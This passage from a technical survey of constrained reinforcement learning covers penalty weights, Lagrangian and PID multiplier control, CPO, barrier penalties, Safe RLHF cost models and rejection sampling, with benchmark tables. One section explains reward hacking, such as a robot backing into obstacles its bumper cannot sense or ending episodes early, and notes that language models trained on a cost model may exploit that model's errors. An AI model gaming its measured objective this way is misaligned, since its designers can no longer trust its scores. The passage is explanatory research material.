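| Varied paths without blocking obstacles, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Several ways around an obstacle, filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision, but it also pushed the arm into positions that the direct demonstrations did not cover. Counting attempts with collisions, π0.5 closed the drawer 45% of the time without the filter and only 5% with it. The policy needed practice in the states that corrections lead to. Training on the same number of varied demonstrations provided that practice without running the filter, and restored most of the lost ability.

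With 20 attempts per cell, there are too few to tell reliably which of the two kinds of varied demonstrations works better, but both did much better than direct paths. Neither kind made the filter unnecessary. Without the filter, π0.5 trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of attempts at the sponge task with familiar obstacles, and in 50% with unfamiliar ones.

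## What does a penalty enforce, and how is its weight set?

A penalty changes what the policy earns, so the behaviour it enforces depends on its weight. Take a problem with one state and two actions. The permitted action pays 0.6. The forbidden action pays 1 and carries a cost of 1, and the penalty subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward for each unit of cost. If the policy chooses the forbidden action with probability $p$, its expected penalised reward is

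$$0.6+(0.4-\lambda)\,p .$$

With a weight below 0.4, this rises with $p$, so the best policy violates the constraint every time. A designer who wants no violations can pick any weight above 0.4, because the best policy then never violates the constraint.

Suppose the designer accepts violations in 10% of choices. The best policy within that limit takes the forbidden action with probability $p=0.1$ and earns $0.9\times0.6+0.1\times1=0.64$. No fixed penalty weight makes this policy the only optimum. At a weight of exactly 0.4, every value of $p$ gives a penalized score of 0.6, so the 10% mixture ties with the policies that always or never violate.

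*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports the same jump in a much larger problem. A simulated four-legged robot earned a reward for running in a wide circle and a penalty for leaving a narrower safe region. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot violated the safety constraint heavily, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to collect any reward.

An entropy bonus of weight $\beta$ smooths the jump, and the best policy then has $p=1/(1+e^{(\lambda-0.4)/\beta})$. For $\beta=0.01$, a penalty weight of $\lambda=0.422$ gives the desired 10%. The result is sensitive to this weight, since 0.412 gives 23% and 0.432 gives 4%.

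### A budget on average cost

The example with a 10% budget is a small constrained Markov decision process. In general, $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return, $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, and the task is to maximise $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi)\le\xi$. The optimal policy may have to be random: in the example, the best deterministic policy within the budget earns only 0.6. Linear programming solves such problems when the states are few and the dynamics are known. For neural networks, most methods start from the Lagrangian,

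$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-\xi\big),$$

and look for the policy that maximises it and the multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ that minimises it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation, which rises while the policy exceeds its budget and can fall once the policy is safely below it.

In the example, the maximum over policies is $0.6+0.1\lambda+\max(0,\,0.4-\lambda)$. This is lowest at $\lambda=0.4$, where it equals 0.64, the best return within the budget. This equality is called a zero duality gap. Paternain and colleagues showed in 2019 that it holds in general for constrained reinforcement learning, as Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) recount in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Searching for the weight $\lambda$ that minimizes this maximum therefore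 finds the right weight and the right return, but not necessarily the right policy, because several policies may tie at that weight.

Lagrangian versions of PPO and similar algorithms train one critic for reward and another for cost. They replace the usual advantage with $A_R-\lambda A_C$, the reward advantage minus the cost advantage weighted by $\lambda$.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

The standard way to set the multiplier is dual ascent. After each policy update $k$, the program measures the average cost and sets

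$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-\xi)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose that in the example $\eta=0.1$, the multiplier stands at 0.395, and the policy reaches its optimum before each change of $\lambda$. The policy violates every time, which raises the multiplier by 0.09 to 0.485. Violations stop, and the multiplier falls by 0.01 per update. Nine updates later it is back at 0.395 and the cycle repeats. Averaged over the cycle, the policies violate 10% of the time and earn 0.64, which is optimal. But each single policy violates either always or never, and training may stop at either kind.

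Smaller policy updates do not remove the cycle. If $p$ moves along its gradient at the rate $0.4-\lambda$, and $\lambda$ moves at the rate $\eta(p-0.1)$, then

$$\ddot p=-\eta\,(p-0.1).$$

This is the equation of a frictionless spring. Starting from $p=0.15$ and $\lambda=0.4$, the violation rate swings between 5% and 15% forever. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the rate exceeds 10%, even while the rate is falling, so it peaks a quarter of a cycle after the rate does.

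*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) plots this quarter-cycle lag in the training of a simulated walking robot. Dual ascent is an integral controller, meaning that it reacts only to the accumulated error, and integral controllers show the same lag when badly tuned. In most real problems, curvature in the reward and cost damps the swings to some extent. The one-state example has no damping because it is linear.

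Proofs that dual ascent converges assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, but a slow multiplier allows many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes effect. When Stooke and colleagues raised the step size, the cost oscillations shrank and eventually disappeared, but the return fell because the multiplier swung between extremes from one update to the next. Solving for the multiplier exactly does not avoid this problem. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, for a fixed policy, the minimising multiplier is zero if the policy is under budget and the largest allowed value if it is over.

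### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the integral controller, one proportional to the current error and one that responds to its rate of change. The result is a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard tool in engineering. After each batch of experience, the program takes these steps:

1. Estimate the average cost $J_C$ and compute the error $\Delta=J_C-\xi$.
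2. Add the error to a running sum, $I\leftarrow\max(0,\,I+\Delta)$.
3. Compute the increase in cost since the last batch, $D=\max(0,\,J_C-J_{C,\text{previous}})$.
4. Set $\lambda=\max(0,\,K_P\Delta+K_I I+K_D D)$, where the three gains $K$ are constants that the designer chooses.
5. Update the policy with the gradient $\frac{1}{1+\lambda}(\nabla J-\lambda\nabla J_C)$. The factor in front keeps a large multiplier from causing a huge step.

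Suppose the budget is 25, the cost has just risen from 30 to 35, the running sum was 100, and the gains are $K_P=0.02$, $K_I=0.001$ and $K_D=0.01$. The multiplier becomes $0.2+0.11+0.05=0.36$. If the cost then drops to 20, the multiplier falls to 0.005 in one update. With the integral term alone, it would have fallen from 0.110 to 0.105.

In the one-state example, the proportional term turns the equation of motion into $\ddot p+K_P\,\dot p+K_I(p-0.1)=0$. The middle term acts as friction, so the violation rate settles at 10%. A derivative term alone would slow the oscillation here without damping it. In noisy training, though, a derivative term is useful because it reacts to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues found that it removed overshoot in one of their hardest tasks.

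The gains themselves need tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of training the cost spent over its limit on a simulated racing-car task. PID control lowered that share from 64% to 49% when the learning algorithm was TRPO, but made almost no difference with DDPG (71% and 72%). The paper's own controller estimates how the cost is drifting and compensates for it. Its target starts at the current cost and gradually tightens towards the limit. This controller still left the cost over the limit for 34% of training with TRPO and 68% with DDPG.

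Handling several constraints at once is harder still. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID multipliers on a task with multiple constraints and found that behaviour was stable only in a narrow range of gains. A limit that must hold in every state needs a separate multiplier for each state, which a network can output. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces oscillation to the multiplier's lag behind the policy and argues that such a network makes the problem worse.

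### Trust-region updates

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, carries no multiplier over from one update to the next. Each update looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those that are close to the current policy and have an estimated cost within the budget:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[A_R\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C\big]\le\xi,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

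The expectations use states that the current policy visits and actions from the new policy. The last condition, the trust region, limits the average divergence between the two policies' action distributions. The algorithm approximates the return and the cost linearly and the divergence quadratically, then solves for the step and its multipliers together. It then shortens the step until the sample estimates satisfy the constraints. If no policy in the trust region meets the budget, a recovery step lowers the cost regardless of the reward.

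In the one-state example, a policy that starts at $p=0.05$ moves towards the forbidden action until it stops at $p=0.1$. The tie does not arise, because each update applies the budget as a limit rather than as a penalty in the objective.

CPO comes with a bound on the worst overshoot. After an update from a policy in the permitted class, the expected cost is at most

$$\xi+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

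where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a modest $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the second term is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so in this case the bound guarantees nothing.

In practice, CPO did much better than its bound. In two tasks with a point-like robot, it held the cost almost exactly at the limit, while dual ascent often overshot or undershot it. Achiam and colleagues also added to the cost a learned prediction of how likely the robot was to enter an unsafe state soon. This safety margin nearly made up for the approximation errors.

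Later comparisons were less favourable to CPO. In the car tasks of the previous section, Oh and colleagues found that CPO had more violations on the way to the goal than any other method and needed far more training to match the others' return.

### Barriers and exact penalties

Another fix is to change the shape of the penalty so that the best policy's cost is at or near the budget. All the methods here apply the penalty to the policy's average cost instead of adding a fixed penalty for each violation.

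A log barrier adds $\mu\log(\xi-J_C(\pi))$ to the objective. The logarithm falls without limit as the cost approaches the budget, which keeps the policy strictly below the budget. In the example the optimum is $p=0.1-2.5\mu$. A strength of $\mu=0.01$ gives a violation rate of 7.5% and a return of 0.63, and lowering $\mu$ to 0.001 gives 9.75% and 0.639. The barrier gives up a little return to keep a margin below the budget. Stooke and colleagues note that the strength needs tuning and that the method typically assumes a policy that already meets the budget. A randomly initialised network may not meet it, and noise in the cost estimate can push even a good policy past the limit, where the logarithm is undefined.

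A quadratic penalty, $\tfrac{c}{2}\max(0,J_C-\xi)^2$, works from any starting point but errs by letting the policy exceed the budget. Its slope is zero at the budget, so a small excess is barely penalized. In the example, the policy settles at $p=0.1+0.4/c$. The augmented Lagrangian removes this error. In its simplest form, it subtracts $\tfrac{c}{2}(J_C-\xi)^2$ from the Lagrangian, which also penalizes falling short of the budget. At $\lambda=0.4$, the objective in the example becomes $0.64-\tfrac{c}{2}(p-0.1)^2$, so the policies no longer tie and $p=0.1$ is the only optimum.

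An exact penalty subtracts $K\max(0,J_C-\xi)$ from the objective, which creates a kink at the budget. Each unit of $p$ adds 0.4 to the penalized objective below the budget and $0.4-K$ above it, so the optimum is exactly $p=0.1$ for any $K$ above 0.4. The linear penalty on slack in barrier filters works for the same reason.

| Objective in the one-state example | Violation rate | Reward before penalty |
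|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.3 per violation | 100% | 1.00 |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 per violation | 0% | 0.60 |
| Log barrier, $\mu=0.01$ | 7.5% | 0.63 |
| Quadratic penalty, $c=10$ | 14% | 0.656 |
| Exact penalty, $K=1$ | 10% | 0.64 |

The threshold for $K$ is the optimal multiplier, which is unknown before training. A designer can choose a large $K$, but the gradient then switches between weakly increasing reward and strongly reducing cost whenever the estimated cost crosses the budget. With noisy estimates, the policy may oscillate around the limit or settle well inside it.

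### Returns and costs on benchmarks

OpenAI released Safety Gym, the first widely used benchmark for these methods, in 2019. Its robots range from a simple point to a quadruped with twelve joints, and they collect reward for reaching goals and costs for touching hazards. Stooke and colleagues report that plain Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed CPO in the original comparison. Their own controllers set a new best result on the benchmark in 2020. Researchers now mostly use its successor, Safety Gymnasium.

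Spoor and colleagues tested how close automatic updates come to the best fixed multiplier on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. They trained PPO with 25 fixed values between 0.1 and 10, picked the best one for each cost limit, and compared it with dual ascent and PID control. The table covers three of the tasks, and each cell gives the return and then the cost, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Cost limit | Best fixed multiplier | Dual ascent | PID |
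|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (point robot) | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| Circle (point robot) | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal (point robot) | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Goal (point robot) | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 25 | 2,862 / 4.8 | 2,746 / 22.3 | 2,965 / 16.8 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |

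No update rule performs best in every case, and the ranking changes with the limit even within one task. All three methods exceed the limit of 25 in the Goal task. The comparison is weaker evidence about PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of gains, with no derivative term.

The fixed multiplier shows traces of the jump in the one-state example. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, its cost averages 284, with a standard deviation of 428 between runs. Since costs cannot be negative, some runs must have gone far over the limit while others stayed well below the average. The same weight can therefore exceed the limit in some runs even when the average cost is within it.

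Yu and colleagues compared more kinds of methods on velocity tasks, in which a robot must run forward without exceeding a speed limit. The cost limit was 25, and each figure is an average over five runs. P3O is a penalty method, and FOCOPS solves a constrained update similar to CPO's using first-order gradients, which take less computation.

| Task | PPO, no constraint | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O | FOCOPS | SDLA |
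|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,978 / 958 | 3,206 / 22.5 | 2,637 / 20.7 | 3,184 / 14.8 | 3,200 / 19.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,922 / 919 | 2,940 / 18.7 | 2,118 / 27.6 | 2,965 / 2.4 | 3,027 / 19.8 |
| Hopper | 2,337 / 550 | 962 / 14.0 | 1,232 / 16.3 | 1,438 / 10.1 | 1,682 / 14.7 |
| Swimmer | 120 / 165 | 65 / 28.0 | 38 / 18.4 | 54 / 29.8 | 116 / 20.4 |
| Walker2d | 6,240 / 903 | 2,982 / 13.5 | 2,714 / 20.5 | 3,117 / 8.8 | 3,147 / 14.2 |

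The last column shows their own method, structural dual adaptation. It computes a new multiplier from each batch by minimising a smooth, curved function, so the multiplier no longer jumps between zero and its maximum. The function uses the average cost and a second average that gives more weight to runs with a high penalised return. As a result, the penalty can start before the policy reaches its budget. If every run has the same cost, the penalty starts at half the budget.

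PPO-Lagrangian's policy was over budget in 38.7% of logged training updates on Ant and 41.7% on Walker2d, although its final costs looked safe. Structural dual adaptation cut these shares to 6.7% and 13.0%. Starting early explains only part of the reduction, because a version that always started at half the budget still exceeded the budget in 24.8% of updates on Ant. The multiplier in structural dual adaptation also changed about ten times as much per update as the one in PPO-Lagrangian, so controlling the cost well evidently requires the multiplier to change at the right time but not to stay steady.

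A low average cost can also hide episodes with a high cost. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs for a car that drives to a goal. A TRPO-Lagrangian agent had a mean cost of 16.7, but one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more. PID control lowered the mean to 13.7, but the worst 1% of episodes still had costs of at least 83. Sauté RL, the paper's own method, adds the remaining budget to the policy's input, so the policy can act more carefully when little is left. Its mean cost was 0.22, and its task score was 2.81, compared with 2.91.

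### What violations teach, and what they cost

A penalty lets the policy take forbidden actions during training and learn from what follows, whereas a mask or filter blocks them. The cost critic learns from those episodes to assign a high expected cost to permitted actions that usually lead to trouble later, such as accelerating towards a distant wall. The policy may also learn how to get back to safety after a mistake. The network stores what it has learned, so no extra components are needed at deployment. In the point-robot experiment of Yang and colleagues, for example, the penalty term accounted for almost all of the success without a filter.

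The first price is the violations themselves. A simulated robot can fall thousands of times, but a real one cannot.

Large weights also make policies too cautious. When Achiam and colleagues started dual ascent with a multiplier of 1,000 in their two point-robot tasks, the policy met its constraint, but its return could fall substantially. *CSPO* (2026) reports a milder effect in its own method with an initial multiplier of 0.1. Returns were lower and part of the safety budget stayed unused. This caution can persist because a policy that avoids a whole region collects no evidence that parts of it are safe.

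When nearly every action is infeasible, a penalty that is the same for every violation gives almost no direction. If the policy puts a probability of 0.001 on the feasible set, a batch of 1,000 independent draws contains no feasible action 37% of the time. Every action in such a batch receives the same penalty, so the penalty does not distinguish between them. The expected gradient towards the feasible set is also close to zero, as it is for the linear loss on the probability of invalid actions. This is one reason why the penalised agents in μRTS hardly improved on larger maps. A graded penalty, such as one on the distance to the feasible set, helps because it ranks the infeasible actions, but it requires a meaningful distance.

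A penalty can also lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured score in a way the designer did not intend. If a robot is penalized only for collisions that its front bumper detects, it can back into obstacles without penalty. If the penalties in a difficult stretch exceed the rewards and the episode can end early, the policy scores higher by ending it. A larger weight makes both problems worse because it increases the benefit of avoiding the measured penalty. A hard mechanism with a faulty test can also fail, but it gives the policy no extra reward for finding the fault.

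### A cost model for language models

Harmfulness in a language model's answers is a natural case for a penalty, because no one can write a reliable yes/no test for it. *Safe RLHF* (2023) treats the problem as a constrained one. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, normally trains one reward model on people's preferences between answers and then trains the language model to score well on it. Safe RLHF collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. It trains a reward model $r$ on the former and a cost model $c$ on the latter, and then solves

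$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le\xi$$

for prompts $x$ and answers $y$. The designers would have preferred a limit on every answer, but found that hard to guarantee and replaced it with a limit on the average. PPO updates the language model with the combined score $r-\lambda c$, and dual ascent adjusts $\lambda$.

Training also penalises divergence from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with weight $\beta$. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$. Like the entropy bonus in the one-state example, this penalty makes the behaviour change smoothly with $\lambda$.

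*BeaverTails* (2023) applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. After training, the whole distribution of costs shifted downwards on prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. However, a cost model measured this shift and a cost model also supplied the training signal, so some of the shift could come from answers that exploit the model's errors.

Constraining the average cost is a further weakness, because very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines an answer as safe if its cost is at most zero. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, so they satisfy a limit of zero although one of them is plainly harmful. Replacing each cost $c$ with $\max(0,c)$ before averaging prevents this, and the same ten answers then average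 0.8, which exceeds the limit.

Other successors change different parts of the method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a formal probabilistic guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, which it argues Safe RLHF lacks. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjusted multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the language model generates its answer, without changing the model's weights.

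## When does redrawing rejected actions work, and why does it fail in narrow feasible regions?

Resampling is the easiest hard constraint to add to a policy because it needs only a yes/no check. Its running time depends on the feasible mass $Z$, the probability that the policy proposes a feasible action. When $Z$ is a few per cent, the extra draws usually take little computation, but when it is tiny, the program may never find a feasible action.

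### The number of draws

The general method, acceptance-rejection sampling, produces samples from a distribution $f$ by drawing from a distribution $g$ that is easier to sample. It requires a constant $C$ such that $f(a)\le C\,g(a)$ for every action $a$. The program draws $a$ from $g$, accepts it with probability $f(a)/(C\,g(a))$, and otherwise draws again. By a theorem in *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024), the accepted draws are independent and follow $f$ exactly, and the acceptance rate is $1/C$.

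For a constrained policy, $g$ is the policy $\pi$ and $f$ is the truncated distribution $\pi/Z$. The smallest valid constant is then $1/Z$, so the sampler accepts every feasible action and rejects all others. This removes the random acceptance step and gives the simple redrawing described earlier, which takes $1/Z$ draws on average.

With $Z=0.001$, an action takes 1,000 draws on average, but one in a hundred takes more than 4,600. Stolz and colleagues object that rejection sampling therefore cannot guarantee a computing time, which matters for a robot that must act many times a second. Drawing in batches shortens the wait on parallel hardware without changing the distribution. Fathi and Lee (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning*, collect 50,000 admissible state-action pairs per iteration this way.

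*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that papers on language models often use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n, which is a different procedure. Best-of-n draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it always returns an answer, even if all $n$ break the constraint.

### A limit on the number of draws

A program with a deadline has to stop after some number $M$ of failed attempts. The chance that all $M$ fail is $(1-Z)^M$.

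| Feasible mass $Z$ | 10 draws all fail | 100 draws all fail | 1,000 draws all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.003% | about 0% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Getting the failure rate down to 1% takes about $4.6/Z$ draws. After a failure, another rule must supply the action, so the executed action follows a mixture of the truncated distribution $\pi_F$ and the fallback distribution $b$:

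$$(1-q)\,\pi_F+q\,b,\qquad q=(1-Z)^M.$$

Suppose the policy is a standard normal, the feasible interval is [1, 1.5], and the fallback is the action 1. Each draw is then feasible with probability $Z=0.092$. With a limit of $M=10$ draws, the fallback is used 38% of the time, which lowers the mean action from 1.22 to 1.14. With $M=50$, it is used 0.8% of the time and the bias nearly disappears. But at $Z=0.001$ and $M=100$, about 90% of actions are the fallback, so the learned policy has little effect.

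A poorly chosen fallback can also break the constraint. When all its attempts fail, the sampler in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) returns one more unfiltered draw from the original model. That is acceptable because the sampler is meant to approximate a target distribution. Under a hard constraint, this last draw would be infeasible with probability $1-Z$. After $M$ failures, Stolz and colleagues instead switch to hit-and-run, a random walk inside the feasible set.

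The fallback changes the gradient as well. Let $V_F$ be the average value of the policy's feasible actions in a state and $Q_b$ the value of the fallback. If the values of later states stay fixed, the gradient of the expected value is

$$(1-q)\,\nabla V_F+M(1-Z)^{M-1}\,(V_F-Q_b)\,\nabla Z .$$

The second term raises the probability that the policy draws a feasible action whenever the fallback is worse than the policy's own feasible actions. If a program records the fallback as if the policy had drawn it, the update leaves out this term and adjusts the probability of the fallback action instead.

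### Why the feasible mass collapses

Suppose the program draws uniformly from a cube and accepts points inside the largest ball that fits. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) gives the acceptance rate in $n$ dimensions as

$$\frac{2\,\pi^{n/2}}{n\,\Gamma(n/2)}\cdot\frac{1}{2^n},$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14159… and $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions.

| Dimensions | Share of the cube inside the ball | Average draws |
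|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 52% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 402 |
| 20 | 0.0000025% | 41 million |

Most of a high-dimensional cube's volume lies near its corners, which the ball doesn't reach. The ball doesn't look narrow, though, because it is as wide as the cube along every axis.

Acceptance probabilities multiply similarly when each action component has its own limit. If a policy independently satisfies each limit 90% of the time, it satisfies all of them 35% of the time with 10 components and 0.5% with 50. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the general rule that an acceptance rate of $c$ in one dimension becomes roughly $c^D$ in $D$ dimensions.

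Long texts have the same problem. If each token has a 0.99 probability of being valid given a valid text so far, a 500-token text is valid with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, and the program needs about 150 attempts on average. Abandoning each attempt at its first invalid token reduces the average number of tokens generated from 76,000 to about 15,000, which is still 30 times the length of the text. At a validity of 0.999 per token, 61% of texts are valid, so a small improvement in the model greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. Adaptive methods for text also learn from each rejected attempt.

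Acceptance sometimes falls more slowly than this. *On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence Sequences* (2026) estimates each region's volume from 25,000 uniform draws in a box fitted around it. The estimates were good in 20 dimensions but much worse in 50. Drawing from the full unit cube instead of the fitted box did far worse. A loose box can make acceptance rare even in few dimensions. In *Sampling of Shape Expressions* (2021), enlarging the box cut the acceptance rate to about 0.06%, and plain rejection did not scale beyond three dimensions.

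In *The Geometric Reasoner*, Zhuang, Wang and Sun (2026) steer a language model's reasoning by proposing small changes to a vector that summarises the model's state. When they imposed a hard limit on how sharply the path of these vectors could bend, 28.5% of proposals passed in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 9.8% in one with 8 billion and under 1.5% in one with 14 billion. They replaced the limit with a penalty. The fall in acceptance is consistent with the effect of dimension, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate that effect.

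### Narrow regions and badly aimed policies

A low $Z$ can have two causes, and they call for different remedies. One is that the policy's mean is far from the feasible interval. For example, a normal policy with mean −3 and standard deviation 1 would need about 35,000 draws on average to hit the interval [1, 1.5]. Training can correct this by moving the mean into the interval and reducing the standard deviation.

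Training cannot widen a narrow feasible region. In one of the bike-sharing tasks of Hung and colleagues, the policy distributes bikes among five stations. The total must be within 5 of 150, and no station may hold more than 40. If the policy draws each allocation uniformly between 0 and 40, about 2.6% of its draws are feasible. If it instead draws from a Gaussian with independent components, centred on a total of 150 and with a standard deviation of 5 bikes per station, about 35% of draws meet the limit on the total. Reaching 95% requires a standard deviation of about 1.1.

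The policy would then satisfy the constraint but barely explore, because it would also stop sampling large transfers of bikes between stations, which leave the total unchanged. If the total had to be exactly 150, the feasible allocations would form a surface with zero volume, so $Z$ would be zero for any policy with an ordinary density over the allocations. This includes every Gaussian of this kind with a positive standard deviation, and redrawing would not help however many draws were allowed.

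A feasible region can also move. Motor commands can often change only by a limited amount per step, so the feasible set is a small box around the previous action. If the box covers a tenth of the range of each of six joints, a uniform draw lands in it once in a million attempts on average. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) argues that ARAM, the resampling method of Hung and colleagues, needs fairly stable feasible sets and cannot directly handle such limits. The feasibility check would still work if the state included the previous action, but the policy must learn to follow the box. A policy that outputs the change in the command would instead face a fixed box around zero.

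Knowledge of the problem can help target the samples better without any learning. In their inventory problem, Fathi and Lee draw 80% of candidate states near expected demand and spread the other 20% over the whole range. They draw order sizes from a similar mixture. This concentrates samples where the system normally operates while still covering unusual situations.

### What accepted and rejected draws teach

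Since resampling produces the truncated distribution, its correct gradient is the same as for masking: $\nabla\log\pi_F=\nabla\log\pi-\nabla\log Z$. A program with a mask can compute $Z$ by summing over the feasible actions. With only a yes/no check it usually cannot, but the draws themselves provide an estimate, because

$$\nabla\log Z=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_F}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

Averaging $\nabla\log\pi$ over several accepted draws in the same state therefore estimates the correction.

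Even the exact gradient does not favour a higher $Z$, because doubling the probability of every feasible action changes neither the executed behaviour nor the return. If the program discards the rejected draws, $Z$ can drift down until sampling stalls. The program also loses direct evidence of where the feasible set ends, which it gathered without interacting with the environment.

Training the policy to imitate its accepted draws can by itself raise $Z$. By the formula above, an update that raises the log-probability of each accepted draw, regardless of reward, follows the gradient of $\log Z$ on average. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives this for language models that answer questions, with the correct answers as the accepted set. When a batch contains no correct answer, the program skips the update. With a limit of $M$ draws, the average update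 is $(1-(1-Z)^M)\,\nabla\log Z$, so imitation is slow when $Z$ is small, which is when the policy most needs it. At $Z=0.001$ and $M=100$, the program skips about nine in ten updates.

### ARAM

Hung and colleagues' method, ARAM (acceptance-rejection with augmented Markov decision processes), keeps the rejected draws and uses them to train the policy. Feasible actions have their normal effects and rewards. For infeasible actions, ARAM adds imaginary transitions that leave the state unchanged, earn no reward and carry a penalty $K$. The program can record these transitions without executing the actions, because their outcomes are known in advance.

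At each step of the environment, the method works as follows:

1. Draw an action from the policy and check it.
2. If the action is infeasible, store the imaginary transition in a separate memory and draw again.
3. If it is feasible, execute it and store the real transition.
4. Update the critic and the policy on a mixture of both memories. The share from the rejected draws starts at 20% and shrinks during training.

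The underlying algorithm is SAC, which reuses stored experience. Its policy update here evaluates actions sampled from the unconstrained policy, not the truncated one. This works because the critic has also learned from rejected actions and can predict their penalty.

The penalty still needs a weight. ARAM trains one network for all weights. Each training iteration draws a random pair of weights for reward and penalty, and both the policy and the critic take the pair as input. In tests the weights were 0.9 and 0.1. In HalfCheetah and Ant, versions of SAC with a single fixed pair did not achieve both a high return and a high share of valid actions. Changing $K$ from 0.05 to 0.2 made little difference.

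Hung and colleagues prove that the best feasible policy of the original problem remains optimal in the augmented one, for any pair of weights. The proof compares repeating an infeasible action forever, which incurs a penalty at each step, with taking a feasible action, which avoids at least one penalty and earns a reward of zero or more. It therefore requires nonnegative rewards, and Hung and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose instead that every feasible action earned −1, the weights were 0.9 on the reward and 0.1 on the penalty, and the penalty $K$ were 0.1. Repeating an infeasible action would lose 0.01 per step and acting feasibly would lose 0.9, so the best policy in the augmented problem would repeat infeasible actions forever. Reacher and bike sharing have negative returns in their usual form, so the guarantee covers them only if their rewards are shifted.

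The experiments covered robot control, network traffic and bike sharing, with five random seeds. The table gives the share of valid actions among 100 draws from the trained policy at each step, before any correction.

| Task | SAC with projection and penalty | Frank-Wolfe updates | ARAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| HalfCheetah | 78% | 97% | 78% |
| Ant | 29% | 99% | 100% |
| Hopper at a target speed | 60% | 94% | 80% |
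| Network traffic | 4% | 92% | 94% |
| Bike sharing, 3 stations | 28% | 73% | 72% |
| Bike sharing, 5 stations | 31% | 84% | 77% |

Training clearly made the policy more likely to propose valid actions. In Reacher, a uniform draw of two torques between −1 and 1 is valid about 4% of the time, compared with 98% for the trained policy. The thin bike-sharing regions have the lowest rates, as expected, but even 72% means only about 1.4 draws per action if the rate is similar in all states. Frank-Wolfe updates produced at least as many valid actions as ARAM in several tasks, but ARAM had the advantage in return and speed.

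In most cases, ARAM solved 100 to 100,000 times fewer quadratic programs than the other methods, which use them to project actions or compute updates. The time per action fell much less, because running the networks also takes time. In four robot tasks, a million evaluation steps took ARAM 45 to 64 seconds and the other methods 67 to 303 seconds, making ARAM 1.3 to 6.8 times as fast. Hung and colleagues kept projection in testing to correct any action that was still infeasible.

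ARAM also had the best return and the highest share of valid actions in a network task with 20 traffic flows and 30 links. This shows that resampling can work in 20 dimensions, but here a policy can easily reach the feasible set because each link has only a maximum load, so sending less traffic is always allowed. Resampling would still fail if the 20 action values had to sum to an exact total.

### Batches of discrete actions

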